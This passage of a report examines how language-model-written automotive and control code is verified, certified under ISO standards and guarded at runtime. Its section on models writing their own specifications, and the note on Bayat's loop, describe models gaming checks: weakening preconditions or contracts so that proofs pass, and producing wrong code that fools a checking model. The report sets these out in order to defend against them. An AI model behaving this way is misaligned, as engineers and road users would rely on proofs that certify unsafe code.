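The "assigns" line forbids the function from changing anything else in memory. Frama-C, an open-source tool, works backwards from the postcondition to find what has to be true when the function starts. It divides this condition into small statements called proof obligations and passes them to solvers. If the function returned 2*v, at least one obligation would remain unproved.

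A loop also needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. If a loop doubles a number by repeatedly adding 2, the invariant is that the result so far equals twice the number of passes. Finding invariants takes skill, and language models can help. Cramer and McIntyre (2025), in *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, removed annotations like these from 16 programs in SPARK, a language used in aviation and train control. GPT-4o, instructed not to change the programs' behaviour, restored enough of them to complete the proof in 50.7% of the test cases. The prover also checks each invariant, so a wrong one only makes the proof fail.

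In *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software*, Patil, Ung and Nyberg (2024) had models write whole modules from specifications, an approach they call spec2code. They used simplified versions of three modules that a scheduler runs every 10 milliseconds in trucks made by Scania. For each module, the models received all seven possible combinations of formal contracts, detailed written requirements and a general summary. The models had one attempt per combination and received no feedback.

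| Module | GPT-4-turbo programs fully proved | GPT-3.5 programs fully proved |
|---|---|---|
| Steering-fluid warning | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Brake lights | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Backup power steering | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

No program written from the general summary alone passed. Formal contracts did not reliably help either, since the proved brake-light program came from written requirements only.

The five GPT-4-turbo programs for backup steering that were fully proved still behaved in three different ways, and Patil and colleagues concluded that the specification allowed several interpretations. A comparison tool could not show that any generated program was equivalent to Scania's own code, partly because the contracts did not describe everything the original did.

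A sample requirement from the study shows how this happens. Under it, the brake lights must be enabled if the truck is in normal operation or limited emergency operation and the supply voltage is not low. On its own, this requirement never forces the lights to be off, so a program that enables them permanently would pass. A human programmer would know that the lights should sometimes be off, but as Patil and colleagues point out, the models had only the specification. They ask whether writing complete specifications would take more effort than the models save.

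In *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (May 2026), Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues studied the steering-fluid module again, along with one that prevents unsafe gear changes in an electric truck. Unlike the earlier study, which removed calls to the truck's other software, they kept them.

Ordinary contracts do not catch a function that delivers the right result but also calls a module it should leave alone, such as one that controls a different warning. A new tool, VerNFR, therefore checks each module's calls against a list of permitted ones and checks that the module sets every variable before reading it.

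| Module | Written by | Contracts proved? | MISRA coding rules | VerNFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering fluid | Scania engineers | Yes, 80 of 80 obligations in 8 seconds | Failed, because of shared header files | Passed |
| Steering fluid | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No, timed out after 600 seconds | Failed | Passed |
| Steering fluid | GPT-4o | No, timed out after 600 seconds | Failed | Passed |
| Gearbox | Scania engineers | Yes, 86 of 86 obligations in 15 seconds | Failed, six violations | Passed |
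| Gearbox | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | Passed | Passed |
| Gearbox | GPT-4o | Yes | Failed | Passed |

The hand-written steering-fluid module was functionally verified, but the generated ones were not. A timeout means only that the solvers did not finish, so a program that timed out may still be correct. Sonnet's versions were twice as long as the 88-line original, but GPT-4o's had 83 lines and also timed out, so length alone does not explain the timeouts.

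The comparison favours the hand-written code. Amilon and colleagues spent about two weeks on each module writing contracts and making sure that the existing code satisfied them. Where the written requirements were unclear, they consulted that code, which the models did not have. The models wrote each version in one attempt, without feedback from the prover. Even so, some of the generated gearbox code passed every check, including the MISRA check that the engineers' code failed. Amilon and colleagues think the engineers' MISRA violations reflect Scania's own coding conventions and do not make the code unsafe.

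### Every place the car could be

Reachability analysis can show where the car could end up, which contracts for single functions cannot. It starts from a range of possible situations and calculates every state that could follow. Suppose a car travels at 19.5 to 20.5 m/s, starts braking after 0.3 to 0.5 seconds and slows at 4 to 6 m/s². It will stop between 37.5 and 62.8 metres ahead. If an obstacle is 59 to 61 metres away, the ranges overlap and the car might hit it. If the deceleration is always at least 4.5 m/s², the longest stopping distance falls to 56.9 metres and the car always stops before the obstacle.

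For motion with steering, software usually cannot calculate the exact set of states, so it calculates a slightly larger one. This can cause false alarms but not missed collisions, provided that the equations and ranges are right.

Symbolic control uses the same kind of calculation to build a controller. An algorithm divides the possible positions and headings into a grid and works out which cells the vehicle could enter from each cell under each command. It then searches for commands that always lead to the target without entering a forbidden cell. The resulting controller is correct by construction, so a language model only has to specify the boundaries, obstacles, start and target, and does not have to write any control code.

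*LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025) compared three strategies for driving a simple simulated vehicle around obstacles. It described 20 environments in three wordings each, giving 60 tasks, and used GPT-4o throughout.

| Strategy | Correct out of 60 |
|---|---|
| The language model plans the path itself | 7 |
| The language model writes the problem, and the algorithm builds the controller | 34 |
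| As above, with a second language model checking the written problem | 39 |

The large improvement, from 7 to 34, came from no longer requiring the model to reason about the vehicle's motion. Nearly all the remaining risk is in translating words into coordinates. If the description places an obstacle's right edge at 6.0 metres and the model writes 5.5, the algorithm will produce a controller that provably avoids the wrong rectangle but may drive through the last half-metre of the real obstacle. The checking model rejected most of the wrong translations but accepted a few.

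The grid also limits this method to small problems. With 100 divisions per quantity, a vehicle's two position coordinates and its heading need a million cells. Adding the position and speed of one other car in the same lane raises that to 10 billion.

### An audit of 174 programs

The fullest published audit of a pool of model-written controllers appears to come from steelmaking. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write Python programs for a simulated rolling mill, which thins a hot slab of steel over several passes. Before each pass, the program chooses how much to reduce the thickness, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The model revised its programs using simulator feedback, much as in the driving systems described earlier.

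The audit checked 174 of these programs against 11 requirements. It looked for suspicious code, calculated ranges, tried to prove the requirements with the SMT solver Z3, and ran 207 test inputs for whatever Z3 could not handle. It took a median of 0.05 seconds per program. The table covers seven of the requirements.

| Requirement | Proved | Counterexample found | Left to tests | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
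| Three safety limits on the reduction (each) | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A thicker slab gets a larger reduction | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| Smaller grains in the steel get a longer wait | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| A higher rolling force gets a lower speed | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| Speed responds to force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |

The perfect safety result is less informative than it looks because the proof mainly establishes that the mask, the list of permitted reductions each program receives before each pass, is safe. Z3 proved that anything on the list respects the three limits, but it could not follow how any of the programs chose from the list. The evidence that the programs stay within it comes from the tests, and the simulator also enforces the list. The proof is still useful, since a car could likewise have a small proved component that limits what a larger unproved program can do.

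The requirements also covered only part of what can go wrong in a mill, because they restricted the commands but not the resulting forces. The best program scored about a third higher than a simple hand-written one, but in 81 test cases it exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for the hand-written program.

An early version of the audit tool reported false proofs. When its translator could not convert a line of code, it sometimes kept the variable's old value. For the best program, Z3 therefore analysed a reduction that was always zero, which trivially satisfies the rule that a thicker slab must not get a smaller reduction. Because of this error, the tool "proved" the rule for 63 programs and "refuted" it for 45. The corrected tool could not decide the question for any of them.

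The best program breaks this rule. With a target of 5 mm, it requests a reduction of 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm, but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. The 207 tests did not detect this. Another mistake made the tool compare a formula with itself, which produced 174 proofs of the rule about waiting times. Only 98 remained after the correction.

Z3's proofs were valid for the formulas it received, so an independent check of those proofs would also have passed. To find such a fault, engineers have to test the verification tool itself, for example on programs known to break the rule.

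Siboni and colleagues then tested the programs in 42 conditions outside the range used to develop them. The hand-written program failed to finish in two and the best generated program in five. In one of those five, it had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. When the slab was 5.400015 mm thick, the remaining reduction was 3.400015 mm, but the mask allowed at most 3.4 mm. The finishing rule applied only if the mask allowed the whole remaining reduction, so the excess of 0.000015 mm kept it from applying. Another rule requested a reduction of 0.5 mm, but the mill ignores any reduction below 1 mm, so the thickness stayed the same and the program repeated the request until time ran out.

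None of the 11 requirements covered this failure, because the program never removed too much steel. Siboni and colleagues give a one-line rule that would have caught it: if at least 1 mm remains and the mask allows a 1 mm reduction, the program must request at least 1 mm.

### Why safety rules need progress rules

The same gap appears in driving rules. A controller that always stops would satisfy all five traffic rules that Yang and colleagues print as examples, so ranking controllers by the number of rules they satisfy can favour one that never crosses the junction. The LangProp program that never set off could also have been proved not to run into other cars.

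Even the following-distance contract has this weakness. The rule gap = 500 metres satisfies it at every speed up to 36 m/s, but a car keeping that gap could hardly use a busy road. The contract also needs an upper limit on the gap, such as 25 metres more than the RSS distance. The 500-metre rule then fails, while the rule gap = 3v + 1 passes because it exceeds the RSS distance by at most about 21 metres.

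A progress rule for a junction needs a deadline and conditions, such as "if the light is green and the exit has been clear for 3 seconds, the car must be moving". Without a deadline, no wait would be long enough to break the rule, because the car could still move later. The conditions are needed because the rule could otherwise force the car into a blocked junction. The problems that Bayat and colleagues used combine progress with safety, because the vehicle must reach the target and avoid the obstacles.

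### How many rounds of repair?

When a proof fails, the developer can return the counterexample to the language model and ask for a correction. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long this takes. It divides the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding the invariants and completing the proof. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and after a failure the model tries the same stage again.

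Each stage takes an average of 1/δ attempts, so the four stages take an average of 4/δ rounds. This is 13.3 rounds if δ is 0.3, 8 if it is 0.5 and 5 if it is 0.8. If δ is 0.5, 99% of runs finish within 17 rounds, which would be a reasonable limit.

The result follows from the strong assumptions that every stage has the same fixed success rate and that earlier attempts have no effect on later ones. Dantas and colleagues report that over 90,000 trials closely matched the formula, but those trials drew random numbers from the same mathematical model. They therefore confirm the arithmetic and provide no evidence about real language models.

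When the stages have different success rates, the average number of rounds is the sum of 1/δ over the stages, where δ is each stage's chance of success per round. In the Munich cruise-control experiment, the rounds spent on each check imply success rates from about 50% for compilation down to 12.5% for the unit tests. The total was 16.3 rounds, whereas applying the lowest rate to all four stages (4/δ) gives 32.

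Differences between tasks cause a larger error. Suppose the success rate δ is 0.9 for half of a developer's tasks and 0.1 for the other half. The average rate of 0.5 gives an estimate of 8 rounds, but the easy tasks take 4.4 rounds and the hard ones take 40, so the actual average is 22. If the specification contradicts itself, or the solver always times out on the model's style of code, δ is zero and the loop never ends.

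More rounds can also make the result less trustworthy. Bayat and colleagues limited their loop to two rounds because in longer loops the code-writing model sometimes learned to produce wrong code that looked valid to the checking model. A formal prover rejects an invalid argument even if it looks plausible, but it does not check whether the specification it receives is the right one.

### When the model also writes the specification

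A language model allowed to edit the whole file could make the proof of the 2-second rule succeed either by correcting the formula or by changing the precondition to "requires 1 <= v <= 19". With the second change, the prover would report success even though the function would still return an unsafe gap at 30 m/s. An impossible precondition, such as a speed both above 10 and below 5, would let the model prove any property of the function.

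*CASP* (Hertzberg, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence on how often editing changes a verdict. The researchers collected 1,180 C files with ACSL contracts from public code, of which 292 passed Frama-C unedited. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could change either the code or the contract, then edited the others for up to seven rounds, and another 177 passed. The researchers asked for minimal changes and inspected every function and its contract in the final collection by hand. They do not report how many of the 177 passed because the model had weakened a contract, so the figure cannot be read as 177 corrected programs.

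Like a test, a contract can also contain the same mistake as the code. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) prints the RSS formula correctly but describes the acceleration a as the front car's, when it is the rear car's. A model that relied on this description could use the wrong car's acceleration in both the program and the contract, and the proof would still succeed.

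The simplest protection is to let people write and approve the contracts, and to reject any version in which the model has changed them. The model can still write the code, the invariants and the contracts of small internal functions, because the prover checks these against the approved contract. Engineers should also prove that the rest of the program respects each precondition. If another function can call min_gap at 30 m/s, this proof would fail for a precondition that limits speed to 19 m/s. Engineers can also insert a deliberate fault, such as a gap of zero, and confirm that the proof fails.

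### What a proof leaves out

The methods in this section prove properties of a program or a model of a vehicle, not of a car on a road. The proof in the opening example assumes that the car can brake at 4 m/s². If a wet road reduces this to 3 m/s², the proof is still valid, but that assumption is no longer true. The gap needed at 20 m/s then grows from 40 metres to 59, and the improved rule's 61 metres are barely enough. At 30 m/s, the car needs 119 metres and the rule gives only 91.

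A proof also doesn't protect against wrong inputs from perception. Yang and colleagues' proof assumes that the object detector misses nothing. They argue that their verified controllers would keep the same formal guarantee in real traffic because a detector was about equally accurate on simulated and real images, but equal accuracy only means that it misses objects about as often in both.

A proof about C code also assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly and that the computer runs it correctly. The contracts above set no time limit, so a function that returns the right gap half a second late still satisfies its contract, even though the car's whole reaction time has passed by then.

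Finally, every proof is limited to the kinds of events in its model. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) illustrates this with a "no comet" assumption, which rules out a comet striking the road. Timber falling from a lorry is a more ordinary example. At 30 m/s, a car 80 metres behind the lorry meets the RSS minimum distance of 79.1 metres, which assumes that whatever is ahead slows at no more than 8 m/s². Timber that stops instantly where it lands breaks that assumption. The car would need 135 metres to guarantee stopping in time, and in the worst case it would hit the timber at about 76 km/h without having violated the rule.

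## Safety standards before release and guards while driving

After testing a generated driving program and proving parts of it correct, a developer still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for public roads. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) guide that decision. ISO 26262 deals with harm caused by faults, ISO 21448 with harm that occurs without any fault, and ISO/PAS 8800 with artificial intelligence inside the vehicle. On the road, a runtime guard, a small trusted component that overrides unsafe commands, can catch some errors that the checks missed.

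### What the ISO standards cover

Under ISO 26262, a developer lists hazards, such as "the car fails to brake for a stationary vehicle", and rates each by the severity of the injuries (S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (E1 to E4), and how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm (C1 to C3). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. The standard's table gives the same result as adding the three numbers: a total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

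Failing to brake on a motorway would rate S3 and E4. If an attentive driver can usually brake instead, controllability might be C2, which gives ASIL C. In a driverless car nobody can take over, so controllability becomes C3 and the result is ASIL D.

A higher safety integrity level requires more evidence. For ASIL D software, the standard highly recommends tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a program brakes when the gap ahead is short and shrinking, one test must make both conditions true, and two more must each make a different condition false.

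ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality. For example, the emergency brake program that Pan and colleagues generated could meet its written requirements and still brake too late. Timber falling from a lorry is another hazard the standard covers. Developers search for such scenarios, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and then change the design or restrict where the car may drive.

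ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, focuses on machine learning in the vehicle, including its training data and output errors. It would apply to a network trained on a language model's labels or rewards. It provides little guidance for a decision tree written by a language model, because the finished tree contains no machine learning. It also gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, so developers have to use the older rules in ISO 26262 for those tools.

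### Can a language model qualify as a software tool?

ISO 26262 requires developers to justify their confidence in tools such as compilers and code generators. A language model that writes safety-related code is such a tool, since its errors can end up in the car. Developers must then assess how likely the rest of the development process is to prevent or detect those errors.

| Confidence that the process prevents or detects the tool's errors | Tool confidence level | Does the tool need qualification? |
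|---|---|---|
| High | TCL1 | No |
| Medium | TCL2 | Yes |
| Low | TCL3 | Yes, by the strictest methods at high ASILs |

At TCL3 and ASIL D, the standard highly recommends validating the tool against its requirements or developing it under a safety standard. Neither suits a general-purpose language model, because nobody can write down the correct output for every prompt and no major model was developed under such a standard. The standard gives less weight to a record of successful use at this level, and that record would be weaker evidence for a new version of the model.

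A developer would therefore more plausibly argue for TCL1, which relies on later checks to catch the model's errors. The same model could be at TCL1 in a company that independently reviews, tests and formally verifies all the code the model writes, and at TCL3 in one that lets the model write the tests for its own code. A model that only writes tests or reviews code also counts as a tool, because it can fail to detect a fault.

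### Does it matter who wrote the code?

One view is that generated code can be treated like handwritten code once it has passed the same checks, because a frozen program behaves the same way whoever wrote it. Carmakers don't put their programmers through tool qualification, even though people also divide by zero and confuse units. If the checks are too weak for generated code, they may be too weak for handwritten code as well.

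The main objection is that passing a check means less when more of the candidates are faulty. Suppose that one in five generated programs has a dangerous fault, that one in twenty human-written programs does, and that the checks catch 99% of the faulty programs in both groups. Among the programs that pass, about 0.25% of the generated ones would still be faulty, compared with 0.05% of the human-written ones. The difference grows if the model has revised its code until it passed, because the remaining faults are the ones these checks miss. If models made fewer mistakes than people, the same calculation would favour generated code.

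This justifies extra evidence, but not a separate kind of approval. A developer can measure how often the model's programs are faulty and how many planted faults the checks detect. Three practical matters also need more care than usual.

For traceability, safety engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also look for code that no requirement explains, which a language model can easily produce. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work. A language model lists the signals that a program uses, and a validator compares them with the vehicle's signal catalogue. The model then converts the program into a chain of events, and software checks their order, for example that the car never accelerates after detecting a pedestrian.

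The demonstration uses three faulty emergency-braking programs. One accelerates towards the pedestrian, one waits for a lidar detection in a car that detects pedestrians only by camera, and one brakes before detecting anyone. The method is a proof of concept, tested on a testbench and in simulation. Its weak point is that the order rules apply to the model's description of the code. If the model leaves out an event, the description can pass even though the program is wrong.

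A conventional code generator produces the same program from the same design, so engineers can keep the design as their master copy. A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, and its provider may withdraw it, so the program itself has to be the master copy. Developers should also store the prompt, model version and settings, because these help explain a fault later even if they can't reproduce the code.

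**Approval after regeneration.** When an engineer changes one threshold in a 1,000-line planner, colleagues can work out which tests the change affects. If a model rewrites the whole planner to make the same change, hundreds of lines may differ, and most of the old evidence no longer applies. It takes less work to ask the model for a small edit and reject any changes outside it. With a rule memory that grows in customers' cars, as in REINS, every new rule would raise this problem.

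### The safety case and the law in late 2026

A safety case brings the evidence together. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a structure of claims, arguments and evidence. For a generated lane-change function, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The function never moves into a gap that is too short | A proof of its contract | Weaker brakes than the proof assumes |
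| The measured gap is accurate enough | Sensor tests in rain and at night | Motorcycles that the detector often misses |
| If the function fails, a guard prevents a collision | Deliberate faults on the car's own computer | A sensor that both depend on |
| The released program is the tested one | Version records | A rewrite after the last test |

The safety case is also central to the first global rules on automated driving systems, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single numerical limit for safe performance. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the manufacturer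 must keep monitoring it after release.

Test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a late proposal that manufacturers document the limitations of every simulation toolchain. This documentation would be especially useful for code that a model has refined in a simulator, since the code may rely on those limitations.

The rules exist in two versions, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Under No. 185, an authority approves the vehicle before sale. No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to a United Nations treaty notice (2026), it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of 30 July, so the objection period ends in late January 2027. The global technical regulation takes effect in a country only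 when that country writes it into national law. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a separate UN group on AI in vehicles plans to submit a reference document in June 2027.

The United States is a party only to the agreement behind the global technical regulation, and its manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says the federal safety standards were designed mainly around human drivers. None of them sets a minimum level of competence for an automated driving system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has begun work on such a standard, but OMB, the White House budget office, lists it at the pre-rule stage, with a first request for comments planned for October 2026.

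A national strategy followed in September. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) explains that the strategy creates no binding obligations, though NHTSA can still investigate defects and oversee recalls. The agency is also preparing voluntary guidance that should cover software updates. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) describes the agency's October proposal, which concerns equipment, not the quality of a planner's decisions.

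Congress could add a safety-case requirement. A draft bill discussed in January 2026 would have required a safety case for every automated driving system but let manufacturers certify it themselves, Smart Cities Dive reports. A House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). By June, Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) still called the path to a comprehensive federal framework uncertain. For now, a US manufacturer needs no federal approval of its planning code before release, whether a person or a model wrote it, although some states require permits for driverless cars.

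No manufacturer appears to have said publicly that its production vehicles run planning code written by a language model. The closest cases are studies of simplified Scania modules, the two-week trial of a coding assistant at AUMOVIO, and cars that run a large model directly. Some generated code may already be in use unannounced, since developers at car companies and their suppliers have access to coding assistants.

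### How a guard overrules a planner

If a trusted component can stop the car in time, the generated planner doesn't have to be right in every scene. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on running systems. In a car it would work as follows:

1. The generated planner proposes a command, such as an acceleration.
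2. A small monitor calculates the worst state the car could reach before a fallback could take effect.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still stop the car safely from there.
4. If so, the car carries out the planner's command. If not, or if the planner misses its deadline, the fallback takes over.
5. The planner regains control only when the car has been safe by an extra margin for some time. Without that margin, control could switch back and forth several times a second.

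The monitor has to switch while there is still room to brake. Suppose a stationary obstacle is s metres ahead and the car is travelling at speed v. The planner might accelerate at up to a until the fallback takes effect after a delay D, and the fallback then brakes at b. The monitor can accept the planner's command only if

s > vD + aD²/2 + (v + aD)²/(2b)

This is the RSS distance for a stationary obstacle. With a check every 0.05 seconds and brakes that take 0.25 seconds to respond, D is 0.3 seconds. The values in the table are calculated for a planner that can accelerate at up to 2 m/s².

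| Speed | Stopping distance without delay, braking at 6 m/s² | Switching point, braking at 6 m/s² | Switching point, braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8.3 m | 12.5 m | 21.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 41.5 m | 76.8 m |
| 30 m/s | 75.0 m | 87.1 m | 165.2 m |

With the car travelling at 20 m/s, a monitor that did not account for the delay would trigger the fallback only when the obstacle was 33.3 metres away. In the worst case, the car would then hit the obstacle at about 10 m/s (36 km/h), even though the fallback worked perfectly.

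A switching point doesn't help if the danger first appears at a shorter distance. When timber lands 80 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s, the car is already past the 87-metre point. If the planner holds the car's speed and the brakes respond after 0.3 seconds, the car still hits the timber at about 25 km/h, though much more slowly than it would without braking.

The monitor needs only a few lines of arithmetic, so engineers can prove it correct far more easily than a planner with hundreds of branches. ISO 26262 allows them to divide an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent components and develop one to ASIL D and the other under ordinary quality management. The monitor could be the ASIL D component and the generated planner the other. But the planner must not be able to overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its processor time, and the monitor has to meet the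 whole safety requirement on its own.

### Filters that correct and monitors that watch

A safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible instead of handing control to a fallback. A common method uses a control barrier function h, which is positive or zero when the car is safe. For a stationary obstacle it could be the spare distance after a full stop:

h = s − v²/(2b)

The filter lets h shrink, but only in proportion to how much is left: dh/dt ≥ −αh. For this h, the condition limits the acceleration to

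acceleration ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

At 20 m/s, with b = 6 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² when the obstacle is 60 metres away. It must brake at 1 m/s² or more at 50 metres, at 4 m/s² or more at 40 metres, and at the full 6 m/s² at 33.3 metres. If the planner wants to hold its speed at 50 metres, the filter changes the commanded acceleration from 0 to −1 m/s². Passengers would find this smoother than sudden full braking, but the car starts to slow earlier. This simple version ignores the delay D, which engineers would have to include in h.

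Runtime verification checks a sequence of events against a written rule while the system runs. For example, a rule might require braking to start within 0.3 seconds of a pedestrian entering the car's path. The monitor starts a timer when it receives the detection, cancels the timer when the brakes engage, and reports a violation if the time runs out.

A plain monitor of this kind reports a violation only after it has happened, which may be too late. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, proposes using language models to help monitors predict what will happen next. A model trained on driving logs might learn that braking usually follows when a pedestrian approaches a crossing, and the monitor could use that prediction to estimate the risk sooner. Ferrando also suggests using language models to translate written requirements into draft rules for monitors. Engineers can do this before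 release, when they have time to check the rules. A monitor can also supervise the output of a language model whose reasoning nobody can verify.

Ferrando wants the monitors to remain formal and would discard unreliable predictions. These are hard to recognise, because a prediction such as "the pedestrian will wait" looks equally plausible whether or not it turns out to be true. A safer rule would let predictions make the car more cautious but never less, while the ordinary monitor keeps running on observed events. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments. Ferrando acknowledges that calls to a language model may take too long for driving, and that certification rules would have to change before evidence gathered at run time could count fully.

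### VLM-CASE: safety limits that follow the weather

All these guards depend on an assumed braking strength. If engineers choose a value for ice, the car crawls on dry asphalt, but a value for asphalt makes the guard switch too late on ice. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, July 2026) uses a vision-language model to adjust the limits to the conditions.

Every two seconds, a model with 8 billion parameters labels the front-camera image by road surface, weather, time of day and artificial lighting. A fixed table converts the road surface into a friction coefficient μ, which is 0.8 for dry, 0.4 for wet and 0.2 for snow. The other three labels give a visibility score o between 0 and 1. An MPC controller running 20 times a second uses the latest values, so it never waits for the model.

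These two numbers set the limits of a "safety envelope", the set of commands that the controller may choose from:

- **Grip.** Braking and cornering share the available friction: √(braking² + cornering²) ≤ μg, where g is the acceleration of gravity.
- **Following distance.** The car must keep the RSS gap, calculated with braking of μg or the brakes' own limit, whichever is lower. Poor visibility adds a margin of (d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α, where d₀, τ and α are constants.
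- **Lane keeping.** The car's worst-case sideways drift must fit within the space left in the lane.

On snow, the total available acceleration is about 1.96 m/s². In a bend with a radius of 100 metres, a car travelling at 12 m/s needs 1.44 m/s² for cornering and can brake at no more than 1.33 m/s² at the same time. A cornering penalty therefore makes the controller slow down before the bend.

**The guarantee** applies to any controller that stays inside the envelope. Such a controller meets these limits, and the RSS argument then rules out rear-end collisions that the car would cause, provided that the labels, friction values and measured distances are right. The formulas also have a gap, because the following distance assumes full braking even in a bend. In the example above, it allows 37 metres for braking to a stop, but a car that also has to follow the bend needs about 41. The extra margins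 may cover the difference, but the published argument doesn't show that they always do.

Yang and colleagues tested the system in CARLA. In the hardest test, the car ahead braked sharply to a stop. Each controller drove 18 runs in each of three conditions, and the table shows how many it completed safely.

| Controller | Dry, clear day | Wet, rainy night | Snow, clear night |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC without an envelope | 100% | 50% | 6% |
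| Vision-language model adjusts the controller's settings | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Envelope fixed for good conditions | 100% | 94% | 50% |
| VLM-CASE | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The comparison with the fixed envelope is the most useful because only the adaptation differs. Adapting friction alone prevented every failure in the snow but left one in the wet. When only visibility was adapted, all the wet runs succeeded but half the snow runs failed. In good conditions, adaptation barely increased the following distance, which averaged 24.0 metres with VLM-CASE and 23.9 with the fixed envelope. At 90 km/h, VLM-CASE's gap grew from 36 metres on a clear day to 66 on an unlit night.

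Even with no failures in 54 runs, the true failure rate could be about 5%, or higher if the three repeats of each scenario were nearly identical. The friction table also matched the simulator exactly, which no table can do for real roads. Black ice has no label of its own. If the model classified it as wet, the controller would calculate a stopping distance of 51 metres from 20 m/s, but at a friction coefficient of 0.1 the car would need 204 metres.

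After training on 8,448 simulated images, the model got all four labels right in 98.3% of test images, up from 42.5% before. At one image every two seconds, the remaining 1.7% would mean an error about every two minutes if errors were spread evenly. Many of these errors would be harmless, such as mistaking a wet road for snow. But mistaking snow for a dry road would loosen the limits when they need to be tight. A cautious design could tighten the limits after a single label for dangerous conditions, such as snow, and loosen them only after several images have received safer labels.

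### When the guard causes the danger

**Needless braking.** A monitor that checks 20 times a second makes 72,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, a car brakes needlessly about once every 14 hours of driving, and a fleet of 1,000 cars driving 10 hours a day brakes needlessly 720 times a day. Waiting for three alarms in a row would remove many of these false alarms, but it adds 0.1 seconds to the delay, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 3 metres.

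A provably correct guard can still accept a command to drive into a pedestrian whom the detector has missed. An MPC controller that rejects infeasible requests has the same limitation, because it relies on the same list of detected objects. A separate sensor helps only if it fails at different times from the main one, but heavy rain can blind a camera and weaken a lidar at the same moment.

**Unsafe fallbacks.** Braking hard is reasonable when there is an obstacle, but it can be dangerous when the alarm is false or the planning software has crashed. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the guard in the front car brakes at 6 m/s². If the driver behind reacts after one second and brakes equally hard, the cars collide at a relative speed of about 22 km/h. If the front car brakes at only 3 m/s² and the driver behind still brakes at 6 m/s², they don't collide, but the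 front car needs 150 metres to stop instead of 75. The fallback therefore has to account for the traffic behind and the reason for the alarm, both of which make it harder to verify.

Pulling over can also cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 6 metres. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after such a crash.

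A fallback that is safe for one car may not be safe for a whole fleet. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, reports that traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power outage drew public scrutiny of self-driving cars in the city. If a power cut switches off the traffic lights across a district and every self-driving car stops to wait for help, hundreds could block junctions and ambulance routes at once.
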